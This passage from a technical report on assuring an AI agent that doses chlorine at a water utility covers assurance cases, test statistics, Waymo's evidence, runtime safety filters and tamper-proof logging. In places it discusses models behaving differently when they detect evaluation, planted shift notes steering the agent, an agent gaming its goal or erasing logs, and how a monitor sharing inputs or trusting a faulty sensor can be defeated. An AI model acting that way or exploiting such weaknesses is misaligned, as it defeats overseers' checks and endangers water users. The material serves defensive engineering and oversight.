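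**Installing updates.** Security staff want to install a patch before attackers exploit the weakness it fixes, while safety engineers want to verify every change before it reaches the process. Suppose the supplier updates the agent every four weeks, and the utility needs three weeks to replay past conditions and review the results. The utility must either run an outdated version for three weeks out of four or install updates before knowing how they affect the dose. A model that learns continuously is even harder to verify because, as ISO/IEC points out, its behaviour gradually moves away from what engineers tested.

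The utility could ask the supplier to separate security patches from changes to the model and its instructions. Staff could then install most patches after a short check that the agent still gives the same answers, and run the full replay only for changes that may affect its decisions. Another way to reduce the work is to adapt a design that *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) describes for cars, in which engineers pair AI that is hard to verify with a simpler monitor that can trigger a safe state. The utility's gateway could serve as this monitor, and its few rules would not change each time the supplier updated the agent. The replay would still matter for requirements the gateway cannot enforce, such as the one for heatwaves.

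Several proposals would combine the two kinds of analysis. PERA reports that many companies define security levels by consequence, starting with nuisances such as a false alarm. A utility that did this could rate a planted note and a dirty sensor on the same scale of harm. It would still need to know something about likely attackers to choose its defences, because a lock that stops a curious employee may not stop a foreign government. According to BSI, TS 22440 covers how security threats can affect the safety of AI, but only as "general considerations".

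STPA-Sec, an extension of STPA, also includes deliberate attacks among the causes of unsafe commands. The utility's security staff and process engineers could work from the same table, with the security staff explaining how someone might plant a note and the engineers explaining how it could affect the water. This would help them find conflicts early, such as a plan to disconnect a PLC that the pump needs.

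Joint analysis cannot make an attack as predictable as equipment faults often are. An engineer may know from maintenance records that the river sensor gets dirty about twice a year, and rarely during a storm. But an attacker can wait for a storm, then blind the sensor and plant a note on the same night. Multiplying the separate probabilities of these events would greatly understate the risk, so the utility should also check whether its requirements still protect the town when the river reading and the shift notes are both false.

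## What evidence would show that an agent behaves acceptably?

A utility that wants to connect its water agent could collect test results, simulation runs, attack reports and a year of clean logs and still not know whether to go ahead. Someone has to explain why this evidence supports a particular conclusion about that plant. Engineers write that explanation as an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use and setting. If the conclusion concerns only safety, they usually call it a safety case.

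### Claim, argument and evidence

The claim is the statement the owner wants others to accept, such as "the agent doses correctly during storms". The evidence might be chlorine readings from last winter's storms. The argument is the reasoning that links the evidence to the claim, and here it would have to include a reason to expect next winter's storms to resemble last winter's. Engineers break a broad claim into narrower ones until each is small enough for evidence to support it directly. *CoDefeater* (2024) points out that such evidence supports a claim without making it certain.

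*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023), which explains Waymo's method for its driverless cars, reports that several industries adopted safety cases after disasters. It quotes the definition in UL 4600, a standard for the safety of autonomous products, under which the argument must be convincing, easy to follow and sound, and covers only the use and setting that the case names. UL 4600 defines "acceptable" as sufficient to achieve the overall risk determined in the safety case, so it gives no number. The utility would have to propose a tolerable risk for its own town and defend it.

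The University of York has developed the method in more detail for machine learning. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) provides reusable argument patterns and a process for building the case while engineers develop the component. The process has six stages, from defining the component's role to installing it, and produces 34 pieces of evidence. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to a machine-learning component that helps a car brake for pedestrians. York's companion method for whole autonomous systems, SACE, starts from the setting in which the system will work and also covers what the system does outside that setting.

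AMLAS fits the water agent poorly. According to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023), it covers models that developers train on examples with known answers before installation, and its safety requirements always concern performance and robustness. The utility has no list of correct set-points and may never see the training data, so its case has to rest on how the finished agent behaves and how well the equipment around it limits damage. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) fits better because it has templates for a safety monitor, which corresponds to the utility's gateway, and for a system that changes over time, as the agent does when the supplier updates it.

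### A case for the water agent

A useful top claim specifies the agent's version, the setting and the tolerable risk. For the utility, it might read "Working through the gateway, version 7 of the agent will send homes water with less than 0.5 mg/L of chlorine no more than once in ten years, as long as the river stays within the tested range." Overdosing needs a separate claim, which would depend mainly on the trip. The ten-year figure is invented, like the rest of the example.

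Four sub-claims could support the claim that an agent behaves acceptably. Each is paired with a doubt that would defeat it if correct. Engineers call such doubts defeaters.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Doubt that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The gateway keeps every set-point within its limits, whatever the agent proposes | Tests of each rule just above and below its threshold, using the real gateway and PLC | A dirty river sensor reports clear water, so the gateway permits a low dose during a storm |
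| Within those limits, the agent chooses suitable set-points in the tested conditions | Simulated storms, replays of past heatwaves, and a year of read-only advice | The simulation underestimates how quickly organic matter uses up chlorine |
| Outsiders cannot steer the agent to a harmful set-point | Specialists spend several weeks writing new attacks on this particular agent | The specialists never tried combining a planted note with a false river reading |
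| Staff find out quickly when any of the first three stops being true | Alarm tests, unannounced water samples, and a contract that requires notice of updates | The supplier changes the model on its own servers and tells nobody |

The argument is that the gateway limits the size of any mistake, testing and attack exercises show that harmful mistakes within those limits are rare, and monitoring keeps the evidence current. The last sub-claim is weaker than it looks because water takes six hours to reach the edge of town. By the time staff detect low chlorine there, they can only stop it from continuing. The utility therefore needs good evidence for the second and third sub-claims before the agent starts work.

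*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) sorts defeaters, or doubts about an assurance case, by which part of the case they challenge. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that a claim is false, such as a sample of 0.4 mg/L from a kitchen tap in March. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, such as the discovery that the analyser behind a year of good readings was out of calibration. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, even though the evidence itself is sound. For example, accurate readings from a year without storms would not show how the agent handles a storm. Undercutting defeaters are easy to miss because every document in the file is correct.

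### How much testing is enough?

Testers can work out what a clean record shows. Suppose the agent has a probability *p* of failing in any one trial and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The tester looks for the value of *p* at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small values of *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher, a record with no failures would occur less than one time in 20. This is different from a 95% chance that the true rate is below the bound.

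For equipment that operates continuously, the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2 is one dangerous failure in a million hours. To show a lower rate than that, the utility would need about three million hours without a failure, which would take one plant 342 years at 8,760 hours a year. A single failure would raise the upper bound on the failure rate from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of hours of operation, and would increase the time needed to more than 540 years.

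The utility's own claim of one underdosing in ten years is far more modest, but it would still take 30 years to support in this way. Counting the agent's changes instead of years does not help. The agent makes 73,000 changes a year, and if none is harmful, the upper bound is one harmful change in about 24,000. At 200 changes a day, that is about three harmful changes a year, the same bound the utility would get by counting one year without harm.

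The changes are not independent trials either. Those made on one wet night all respond to the same river, so an agent that misjudges the storm may be wrong 60 times in a row. For the claim about storms, the number of trials is the number of storms. If the river has four serious storms in a year and the agent handles them all, its chance of failing in the next one could still be as high as 53%. (With so few trials, the approximation 3/*n* is too rough, and the figure comes from the exact equation.)

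### Shortening the wait

Tests in a simulated plant can skip the uneventful weeks. About 40 storms occur in ten years, so if the agent fails only in storms, the utility needs to show that the agent fails in at most one in 40. That takes 120 simulated storms without a failure. If each storm lasts three days, the agent makes 72,000 decisions, slightly fewer than in a normal year. At five seconds per decision, the whole test takes about four days.

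Even three million simulated hours would be feasible, because a hundred copies of the agent running in parallel could make the 25 million decisions in about two weeks. The simulator's realism is a bigger obstacle than computing time, since the failure rate measured in the simulator applies to the town only if the simulated river behaves like the real one. The utility can check this by simulating past storms and comparing the results with the chlorine readings staff recorded at the time. Car makers face the same problem, and Favarò and colleagues mention a proposal within the United Nations' vehicle-regulation work for judging how credible a company's virtual tests are.

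The 120 storms must also be a fair sample of future storms. If the utility has records of only 40, running each three times does not produce 120 independent trials. The repeats show how much the agent's randomness affects the results, but they don't test it on more storms. If someone corrects the agent's instructions after a failure and reruns the same storms, the agent may pass because the instructions have been fitted to those storms. The utility therefore needs to hold some storms back for the final test.

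Testers should record what the agent proposed as well as what the gateway allowed. Otherwise, the gateway's minimum of 1.0 mg/L would hide the agent's mistakes in every storm except those in which a dirty river sensor wrongly reports clear water. The agent's judgement matters most in those storms, so the simulations should include some of them.

In **hardware-in-the-loop tests**, engineers connect the real PLC and gateway to a simulated pump, river and pipe network. PLCBench used a similar arrangement to test attacks. These tests can reveal faults that a pure simulation would miss, such as a gateway that reads the set-point in the wrong units or a PLC that takes 20 minutes instead of 15 to switch to its standard dose. Because real hardware runs in real time, they add few hours to the total. They mainly support the first sub-claim, about the gateway.

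If 342 plants used the same agent, they would accumulate three million hours in a year. But the plants would have to be alike, because a plant on a mountain reservoir adds almost nothing to the evidence about storms on a muddy river. The software would also have to stay the same for the whole year. Under the four-week update cycle considered earlier, each version would run for 672 hours per plant, so it would take about 4,500 plants to collect three million hours on one version.

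### Where the formula misleads

The 3/*n* rule works when the trials are a random sample of the situations the agent will face and the agent stays the same throughout. Both conditions are reasonable to assume for a batch of pressure switches, but they can fail in several ways for an agent.

Attackers choose their inputs deliberately, so tests on ordinary inputs don't show how well an agent resists attack. If 3,000 ordinary shift notes produce no harmful set-point, the utility can say that probably fewer than one ordinary note in 1,000 would cause one, but it learns nothing about a note that someone has spent a week refining. In CAISI's hijacking tests, attacks written for a particular model succeeded far more often than the strongest attack already known. More useful evidence would be a record of how many specialists tried to attack the agent, for how long, with what access, and how close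 they came to succeeding. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle et al., 2025) treats cybersecurity similarly. It assesses how difficult an attack would be to develop and carry out and how severe the consequences could be, and considers the likelihood of an attempt only when information about that likelihood is available.

Conditions can also change. The river may become warmer, a new housing estate may lengthen the pipe network, or a farm upstream may change its fertiliser. Each hour of testing is evidence of how the agent behaves in the conditions at that time, so a single total of hours can hide large gaps. The utility should instead keep a table of tested hours by river temperature, cloudiness and flow. Empty cells would show staff which conditions have not been tested, and the agent should only give advice in those conditions until staff have evidence from them.

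Software that can recognise a test poses a problem safety engineers rarely had with conventional equipment. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that evaluations are the main evidence in AI developers' safety cases, and that a model which detects an evaluation may behave differently in it. The model may behave better than it would in real use because it is being watched, or worse because it treats everything in the simulation as unreal. AISI had the same doubt about its hacking challenge.

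Research shows that models can behave differently when they are aware of being tested, but not how large this effect would be for a water agent. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises earlier work showing that leading models, when asked, can tell records of tests from records of real use well above chance. When researchers artificially strengthened or weakened a model's awareness of being tested, its behaviour changed, but the size and direction of the change varied between models. In open-weight models that reason step by step, adding or removing remarks about being tested had at most small effects on the answers. Other work suggests that training may lead a model to behave more safely in tests even if it never mentions them, so searching the agent's explanations for the word "test" is not enough to rule this out.

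*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, adds that evaluation awareness takes several forms, and that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which form was measured. The agent's narrow task may reduce the problem, since choosing a number from a few readings leaves less room to feign good behaviour than a conversation does, but the utility has no grounds to assume that the effect is zero.

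The utility can make tests harder to recognise by using the same connection and instructions as in live operation, and recorded data with all its gaps and noise. A simulated river whose readings change too smoothly would be an obvious clue. Read-only operation on the live plant is better evidence, but the agent might still infer that nobody is acting on its advice, because the chlorine follows the operator's set-points and not the agent's. The utility should therefore compare the agent's choices in similar river conditions before and after it gains control, and treat any marked difference as a reason to withdraw that control.

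When a supplier updates the agent, evidence from the earlier version may no longer apply. Four weeks without a failure on one version are consistent with a true rate of one failure every nine days, so the utility can never build up much direct evidence if it starts again with each release. Starting again may be too strict after a small correction, but carrying over all the old evidence would be reckless after a change of model. In the 2025 paper, Favarò and colleagues approve one specific combination of hardware and software at a time, and count data from earlier releases only where it is still relevant to the new release's behaviour. Old data may deserve less weight after a larger change. At the utility, the replay of past storms suggested under change control would show which decisions changed, and staff could then decide what evidence to keep.

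### When to reassess

A case needs a list of events that reopen it, and the utility should agree on this list before the agent starts work. Otherwise staff may be tempted to decide, after each event, that it was too small to count. An illustrative list for the water agent might be:

- The supplier changes the model, its instructions or the tools it can use.
- The river moves outside the tested range, or the utility starts drawing water from another source.
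- Chlorine at the edge of town falls below 0.7 mg/L.
- The agent's live set-points differ from its choices in matching tests by more than 0.1 mg/L on average.
- Someone publishes an attack that works on the same model, or another plant reports an incident with it.
- An assumption in the case proves wrong, for example because water now takes nine hours to reach the edge of town instead of six.

The last event is easy to overlook if nobody wrote the assumption down. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes recording the assumptions behind each doubt, its possible impact, and the reasons for including or dismissing it, so that reviewers know when to look again. The engineer who dismissed a worry about delay because "water arrives within six hours" would record that reason, and a colleague could find it when the new pipes went in.

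How much to reassess would depend on what had changed. A new model would have to be tested on new storms and new attacks, and go back to giving read-only advice. A published attack might require only a few days of security tests. Favarò and colleagues treat approval as a decision about both whether and how to release software. They set gradual rollout periods, cap the total mileage and decide how to divide it between cities. The utility could similarly let a new version make 20 changes a day in calm weather before allowing the full 200. Readings from this trial would become part of the case, along with other evidence from operation.

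### Waymo's evidence

Waymo has published more about the safety of AI in charge of physical equipment than any other company considered here. Its safety case covers hazards in the design of the car and its equipment, in how the car drives, and in the service around it, such as remote assistance and maintenance. The 2025 paper lists twelve criteria that Waymo reviews before each release, including predicted collisions, compliance with road rules, behaviour near pedestrians and cyclists, and monitoring of cars in service. No criterion is sufficient alone. A safety board uses judgement to weigh them together, because Waymo does not think total risk can currently be reduced to a single number.

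The papers explain the method, but an outsider cannot use them to check the conclusion. Favarò and colleagues call the 2023 publication "a methods paper, not a results paper". The 2025 paper omits the targets for the twelve criteria, on the grounds that industry and regulators must first agree on what to measure. Waymo (2025) says the industry has no consensus on how to build the case for deployment.

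By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. On 24 September, Waymo announced that they had been in 82% fewer crashes that caused injuries than human drivers would have been over the same distance in the same areas, and in 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death. Based on the figures on Waymo's data page, its cars had about three of these more serious crashes, where human drivers would have had 58. Chance could hardly explain so large a gap, even though three is a small number.

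The Los Angeles Times article *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) reports that Waymo had no crashes with serious or fatal injuries in 67 million miles in Los Angeles, where the company would have expected about 11 from human drivers. By the 3/*n* rule, Waymo's true average over that distance could still be as high as three such crashes. The record therefore supports a reduction of at least about 70% compared with human drivers, but not of 100%.

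An outside study reached a similar conclusion. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US research body, examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo had a 68% lower rate than human drivers of crashes that people would typically report to the police, and an 81% lower rate of injury crashes. The results varied by city, from 76% lower in Phoenix to 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistency in what counts as reportable may explain some of the variation.

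The IIHS study's analysis was independent, but the crash reports and mileage both came from Waymo. Federal rules do not require companies to report mileage, so IIHS could not calculate a crash rate for Waymo's competitors. Its researchers also had to read the crash descriptions and judge which crashes a reasonable person would have reported. IIHS considers the present data system inadequate for monitoring a large expansion.

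Critics say people generalise too far from the results. Experts quoted by the Los Angeles Times say the cars have operated in controlled settings with mild weather. Sceptics add that companies have an incentive to under-report and that the software is changing quickly. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars use only urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Waymo acknowledges some of these limits. Its benchmarks exclude motorways, and none of its main cities has much snow. Its strongest answer on under-reporting is that it must report every crash with an alleged injury, whereas police never hear about roughly a third of human drivers' injury crashes.

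A deeper objection is that being safer than the average human driver may not be enough. That average includes people who are drunk, asleep or looking at a phone, and Streetsblog USA considers it far too low a bar. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) argues that even a car with a lower overall risk than a human driver may be unacceptable if, for example, it shifts risk from one group to another or behaves negligently. Waymo's figures partly address the concern about shifting risk, because injury crashes fell by 93% for pedestrians and 86% for cyclists, but they do not address the concern about negligence. The cars that passed stopped school buses before and after a recall caused no reported collisions, so their behaviour would not appear in any injury statistic.

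Waymo argues that its cars are safe enough in a safety case before a release, and uses the crash record afterwards to check that prediction, not as the proof itself. Favarò and colleagues (2023) warn that aggregate figures may hide poor behaviour in particular situations, so they combine those figures with evidence from particular situations. In some of its testing, Waymo also compares its software with a model of an attentive, unimpaired driver, a more demanding standard than the average driver.

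The water utility can copy the method more easily than it can gather comparable evidence, because it has only one plant and no public record of how often human operators underdose a town. It could build a modest benchmark from its own logs by counting how often chlorine at the edge of town fell below 0.5 mg/L in the ten years before it began using the agent. The comparison would be fair only if storms and sampling were about as frequent in those years as they were afterwards. The utility also has to get information about what changed in a software release from its supplier, whereas Waymo can find this out itself because it develops the software it operates.

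### Can the people who want approval judge the evidence?

People who write assurance cases usually want the system to pass. Nancy Leveson, who developed the hazard analysis used earlier for the water agent, has criticised safety cases for this reason, and Favarò and colleagues accept that safety cases are naturally prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour whatever supports an existing belief. The writers may assemble the case after the design is finished and leave out unfavourable results. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) reports that this bias has contributed to severe accidents, and *CoDefeater* gives the crash of a British Nimrod military aircraft as an example.

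The utility would be especially exposed to this because it will have paid for the agent before anyone writes the case, and the manager who signs the case may have chosen the supplier. A year of good readings is persuasive to someone who hopes the agent works, even if the agent faced no storms that year.

Independent review is one response. Waymo has a team led by certified safety experts write its case, separately from the staff who developed the methods and carried them out. Those staff check the description for accuracy, and another reviewer looks for bias. However, the reviewers work for the same company as the people whose work they assess. External reviewers avoid this problem, but *Assurance 2.0* (2020) observes that they usually take part only occasionally and mostly near the end, when changing the design is expensive.

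*Assurance 2.0* calls for a systematic search for defeaters, or doubts about an assurance case, from the start, with both the doubts and the answers documented. It also describes a counter-case, an assurance case for the opposite of the top claim. The team that developed the 2021 safety-case templates held workshops with the UK Ministry of Defence and experts from the United States and Germany to find defeaters. Researchers have also tried using language models to suggest doubts that a case's authors missed.

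Listing defeaters can also become a formality. *Defeater Cards* warns of "confidence-inflating" defeaters, and of numerical confidence scores that people can manipulate to look rigorous. A case with 50 trivial doubts, all answered, may look stronger than one with three serious doubts, one of them still open. A reader should therefore check whether any doubt led the people who wrote the case to lower a limit, repeat a test or narrow the claim. If none did, the search for doubts was probably not serious.

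The utility could adopt these safeguards on a small scale. Before testing begins, it would write down the results that would make it reject the agent, much as Waymo sets its targets ahead of each review. It could then pay a process engineer from another utility, with no stake in the purchase, to write the case against the agent with full access to the logs and the simulator. The engineer would argue that the agent will underdose the town within two years and try to find a storm in which this happens.

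## How can an agent be limited and monitored while it runs?

No set of tests will include every storm, so the utility also needs protection while the agent doses the town's water. Runtime assurance pairs a complex controller with a simpler, trusted component that checks the controller as it runs and takes over when a limit is near. It can give a firm guarantee, but only against harms that an engineer has written down as limits and that the plant can measure or predict. For other harms, the utility depends on records and monitoring, which detect problems later and raise many false alarms.

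### How runtime assurance works

Fighter aircraft already use the method. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a training flight in May 2016 on which a student pilot lost consciousness in a tight turn. His F-16 dived from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. The aircraft's ground-collision avoidance system, Auto GCAS, predicted a crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up with less than 3,000 feet to spare. The system needed no information about what was wrong with the pilot, so it would also work if an AI were flying.

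At the water utility, the gateway between the agent and the PLC could do this job. In the design considered so far, it compares each proposed set-point with fixed rules. For runtime assurance it would also predict the result:

1. The agent proposes a set-point.
2. The gateway reads the chlorine level and river conditions, and uses a simple model of the plant to predict what the set-point would do over the next seven minutes.
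3. It checks whether a backup dose could still keep the water within its limits from that point on.
4. If so, it passes the set-point to the PLC. If not, the backup dose takes over.

The third step matters because a plant can be within its limits and already be certain to break them. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 100 miles per hour, two feet from a wall, which has not hit anything yet but cannot be stopped in time. They therefore distinguish the constraint set, which contains every condition that currently breaks no limit, from the safe set, which contains only those conditions from which the controller can keep the plant within its limits.

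The utility faces the same problem as the car. Suppose the analyser at the edge of town reads a healthy 0.7 mg/L, but the plant has been sending out weak water for three hours. The dosing pump can't strengthen water that is already in the pipes. The gateway has to make its check before water leaves the plant, because a monitor that waited for a low reading at the edge of town would always be six hours late.

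The backup must be simple enough for an engineer to verify, and it must suit the conditions in which it takes over. For the utility, that could mean the standard dose of 1.2 mg/L in ordinary weather and, say, 1.5 mg/L during storms.

### The Simplex architecture and ASTM F3269

The best-known form of runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture, in which a monitor switches between an advanced controller and a simpler safety controller. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) describes later versions, including Neural Simplex, which supervises a neural network, and Distributed Simplex, which gives each of several agents its own local check. A utility with one agent for chlorine and another for pumping might need something like the distributed version. *ADMITBench* (2026) describes Black-Box Simplex, which is for controllers whose internal workings are unavailable, as those of the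 supplier's model would be to the utility.

The designer has to decide when the advanced controller gets control back. In an unlatched design, it regains control as soon as the danger has passed. On the night of the storm, this could make the dose swing back and forth, because the agent would propose 0.6 mg/L again once it regained control and the backup would take over again. A latched design keeps the backup in charge until a separate condition for release is met. The utility could require that the river has been clear for five hours and that the operator has looked at the agent's last few proposals.

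ASTM International, a standards body, publishes a standard practice for runtime assurance in aircraft, F3269. The 2017 edition covered unmanned aircraft with functions too complex to verify in the usual way, and the 2021 edition extended it to aircraft systems in general. The utility can use the method but could not claim to comply with the standard.

Runtime assurance appeals to the utility mainly because its guarantee does not depend on the agent. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers can change the controller without having to verify the safety mechanism that supervises it again. They also say that runtime assurance should increase existing confidence in a controller, not substitute for it.

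The gateway also has to be more trustworthy than the agent. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) warns that this depends on where the designer draws the boundary around the untrusted part. If the boundary is in the wrong place, the monitor and the AI can need the same level of assurance, which defeats the monitor's purpose or greatly raises the cost. For example, if the gateway took its rainfall figure from the agent that reads the shift notes, a planted note could mislead both the agent and the gateway. The gateway should therefore take its readings directly from the sensors.

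### One filter worked through

A switch is abrupt, and engineers often prefer a safety filter, which changes a command only as much as safety requires. Many filters use a control barrier function, usually written *h*, which measures the distance to a limit. It is positive inside the limit, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. For the utility's upper limit of 2.0 mg/L, with *c* as the chlorine level at the plant's outlet:

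*h* = 2.0 − *c*

The filter accepts a set-point only if the predicted next value of *h* is at least (1 − γ) times the present one:

*h*(next) ≥ (1 − γ) × *h*(now)

The engineer chooses γ, a number between 0 and 1, as the fraction of the remaining distance to the limit that the agent may use up in one change. With γ = 0, the level may not rise at all, and with γ = 1 it may go straight to the limit. Suppose γ is 0.25 and the level measured at the outlet is 1.6 mg/L. Then *h* is 0.4, the next *h* must be at least 0.3, and the next level may be at most 1.7 mg/L.

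To turn this into a limit on the set-point, the filter needs a model of the plant. In a very simple one, the outlet level moves halfway to the set-point in seven minutes. If the agent proposes 2.0 mg/L, the predicted level is 1.8, which is too high. The filter replaces the proposal with 1.8 mg/L, for which the predicted level is exactly 1.7. If the agent keeps asking for the maximum, the next few changes look like this:

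| Level now (mg/L) | *h* now | Highest permitted next level | Highest permitted set-point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.600 | 0.400 | 1.700 | 1.800 |
| 1.700 | 0.300 | 1.775 | 1.850 |
| 1.775 | 0.225 | 1.831 | 1.888 |
| 1.831 | 0.169 | 1.873 | 1.916 |

The permitted rise shrinks as the level approaches the limit. After *n* changes, *h* is still at least 0.75ⁿ × 0.4. This is always above zero, so the level could reach 1.977 mg/L after ten changes but could never exceed 2.0. The filter interferes much less when the level is far from the limit. At 1.0 mg/L it permits a rise to 1.25 in one change, so the agent can still respond quickly when a storm arrives.

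### What the filter guarantees

If the concentration starts within the limit, it stays there whatever the agent proposes, even if a planted note, a faulty update or a misjudged storm leads to a bad proposal. This holds only if the model predicts the next concentration correctly and some available set-point always satisfies the rule. If the flow of water suddenly halved when the concentration was 1.95, it might jump past 2.0 before any set-point could bring it down.

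An engineer can allow for an imperfect model by adding a margin. If predictions may be wrong by up to 0.05 mg/L, the filter can raise the minimum it requires for the next predicted *h* by 0.05. At 1.6 mg/L, the predicted level may then rise only to 1.65. At 1.8, the filter without a margin would allow a rise of a quarter of the remaining 0.2 mg/L, which is 0.05. The margin cancels that allowance, so the filter permits no further predicted rise and the agent loses the last 0.2 mg/L of its range.

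A wrong sensor defeats the filter more completely. Suppose the outlet analyser reads 0.3 mg/L too low, showing 1.6 when the true level is 1.9. The filter permits a reading of 1.7 and then 1.775, but the true levels are 2.0 and 2.075, so the second change puts the water over the limit even though every calculation was correct. Hobbs and colleagues recommend checking that incoming data are within a reasonable range and that each component is still sending signals. These checks would detect a dead analyser but not one with a plausible error. To detect that error, the utility needs a second analyser. The trip at 3.0 mg/L still limits an overdose if it has its own sensor.

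The filter also does not guard against harms that nobody has expressed as a limit. An engineer could add a second function for the lower limit, *h* = *c* − 0.5, but the agent's 0.6 mg/L on the night of the storm would satisfy it, because *h* would be 0.1, which is positive. The function describes water at the plant, so it does not cover the harm at the edge of town.

To include that harm, the engineer must model what happens in the pipes. Suppose the level falls by 0.1 mg/L on the way to the edge of town on a clear day and by 0.4 mg/L after a storm. An outlet level of 0.6 mg/L then leaves 0.5 at the edge of town on the clear day but only 0.2 after the storm, when keeping it at 0.5 would take at least 0.9 at the outlet. The gateway's storm minimum of 1.0 mg/L is a crude version of this calculation with a small margin. Harmful by-products and the agent's habit of dosing well only for the ten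 o'clock test would each need another function, and the filter won't cover hazards that the hazard analysis missed.

### Results with learned and language-model controllers

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter of this family that supervised a human pilot in a modified F-16 on five flights in September 2024. The filter blends the pilot's command with a backup manoeuvre, giving the backup more weight as the aircraft nears a limit. Building it required a model of the aircraft, a function *h* for each limit and a backup manoeuvre, in this case a level turn. The pilot deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. The filter passed all 14 tests, although the measured g-force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g.

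Singletary and colleagues attribute the overshoot to their simplified model of how the aircraft's controls respond. They also report that the aircraft bobbed gently when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, and that the filter began to act some distance above the altitude floor. The flights show that the method works on a fast and dangerous machine. The researchers did not test it with an AI pilot, although the filter does not depend on who gives the commands.

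Tests with learned controllers mostly use simulations, and their results depend heavily on the quality of the filter. In *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a learned controller balancing a pole on a moving cart broke its limits in 23.0% of time steps without a filter and in none with one, and its score hardly changed. Across the tasks in that work, the filter's prediction error was the main indicator of how well it worked. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) tested a physical robot following a path and found that engineers had to add safety margins because the robot moved in ways their model did not include. The utility can expect to need similar margins when it moves from a simulated river to a real one.

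A safety filter that intervenes too often can prevent fewer failures than one that intervenes less. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) compared learned filters. Without a filter, the controller broke its limits in 46% of 50 trials. One filter cut this to 2%, but an overcautious one cut it only to 22%, because it handed control to its backup too often and the backup was not good enough. A fixed chlorine dose has the same weakness as a backup, since a gateway that reverted to 1.2 mg/L too readily would put the town on a dose chosen for average weather. The 2% figure represents one failure in 50 trials, which is consistent with a true rate as high as about 9%.

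There is less evidence for language-model agents. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) adapts the structure of a safety filter to AI agents, with a monitor, a fallback policy and a rule for when to intervene. ADMITBench is a benchmark in which a language model proposes an industrial action and an independent evaluator records the first check that the proposal fails. It does not offer the formal guarantees of a verified safety system. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) treats it as an open question whether such methods transfer to language-model agents, partly because these agents fail through faulty reasoning and ignored protocols rather than hardware faults or clear errors in logic.

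The difficulty is greatest for an agent that can do many kinds of things. Nobody can write a function *h* for "sends a misleading email". The water agent is an unusually easy case because it only proposes one number, whose effect on the chlorine follows known chemistry. Even so, *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper, argues that no single layer of enforcement, however well built, is adequate for a language-model agent. The utility's experience with the dirty river sensor supports that view. Its limits on shift notes, its gateway and its trip give it at least three places to stop a bad dose.

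A model's own refusals cannot replace these layers. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark of robot control, includes a hazardous task that ends with lighting a candle. One model refused every time researchers gave it the task in a chat, but lit the candle every time it controlled a simulated robot. A supplier's assurance that its model declines dangerous requests may therefore be weak evidence of how the model will behave once it is connected to a pump.

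Safety filters that model providers run on their own servers can also interrupt an agent. In SayDo, they ended at least one turn by Claude Fable 5.2 in 42 of its 340 laboratory episodes. A provider's filter could likewise cut off a utility's agent while it was reasoning about chlorine during a storm. The utility should treat this like any other silence from the agent and switch to the backup dose.

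### What to record

As in testing, the records must show what the agent proposed as well as what the PLC did, because the gateway can keep the water readings normal while the agent's judgement gets worse. CISA and its partner agencies advise owners to log the inputs and outputs of AI components, with timestamps. One entry from the night of the storm might contain:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Time | 03:52, from a clock that all the plant's systems share |
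| Identity | Chlorine agent, version 7, authorised by the night operator |
| Inputs | Outlet chlorine 1.02 mg/L, river cloudy, forecast and shift notes exactly as received |
| Proposed action | Set-point of 0.9 mg/L |
| Gateway's decision | Refused because of the storm minimum of 1.0 mg/L |
| Executed action | Set-point stays at 1.0 mg/L |
| Result | Outlet 1.01 mg/L at 03:59, with the edge-of-town reading to follow at 09:52 |

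The shared clock is easy to neglect. If the clock on the agent's server were seven minutes slow, an engineer would match each proposal with the plant's response to a different proposal.

The agent must not be able to change these records, because an agent that has been hijacked or is gaming its goal could remove evidence that investigators will need after an incident. The gateway should write the records from its own readings and send them through a one-way link to a store that the agent's account cannot reach. Each entry can also include a cryptographic fingerprint of the previous one, so that an altered entry no longer matches the fingerprint in the next. Someone who controlled the whole store could still recompute the fingerprints, so the utility should keep a copy of each day's last fingerprint elsewhere.

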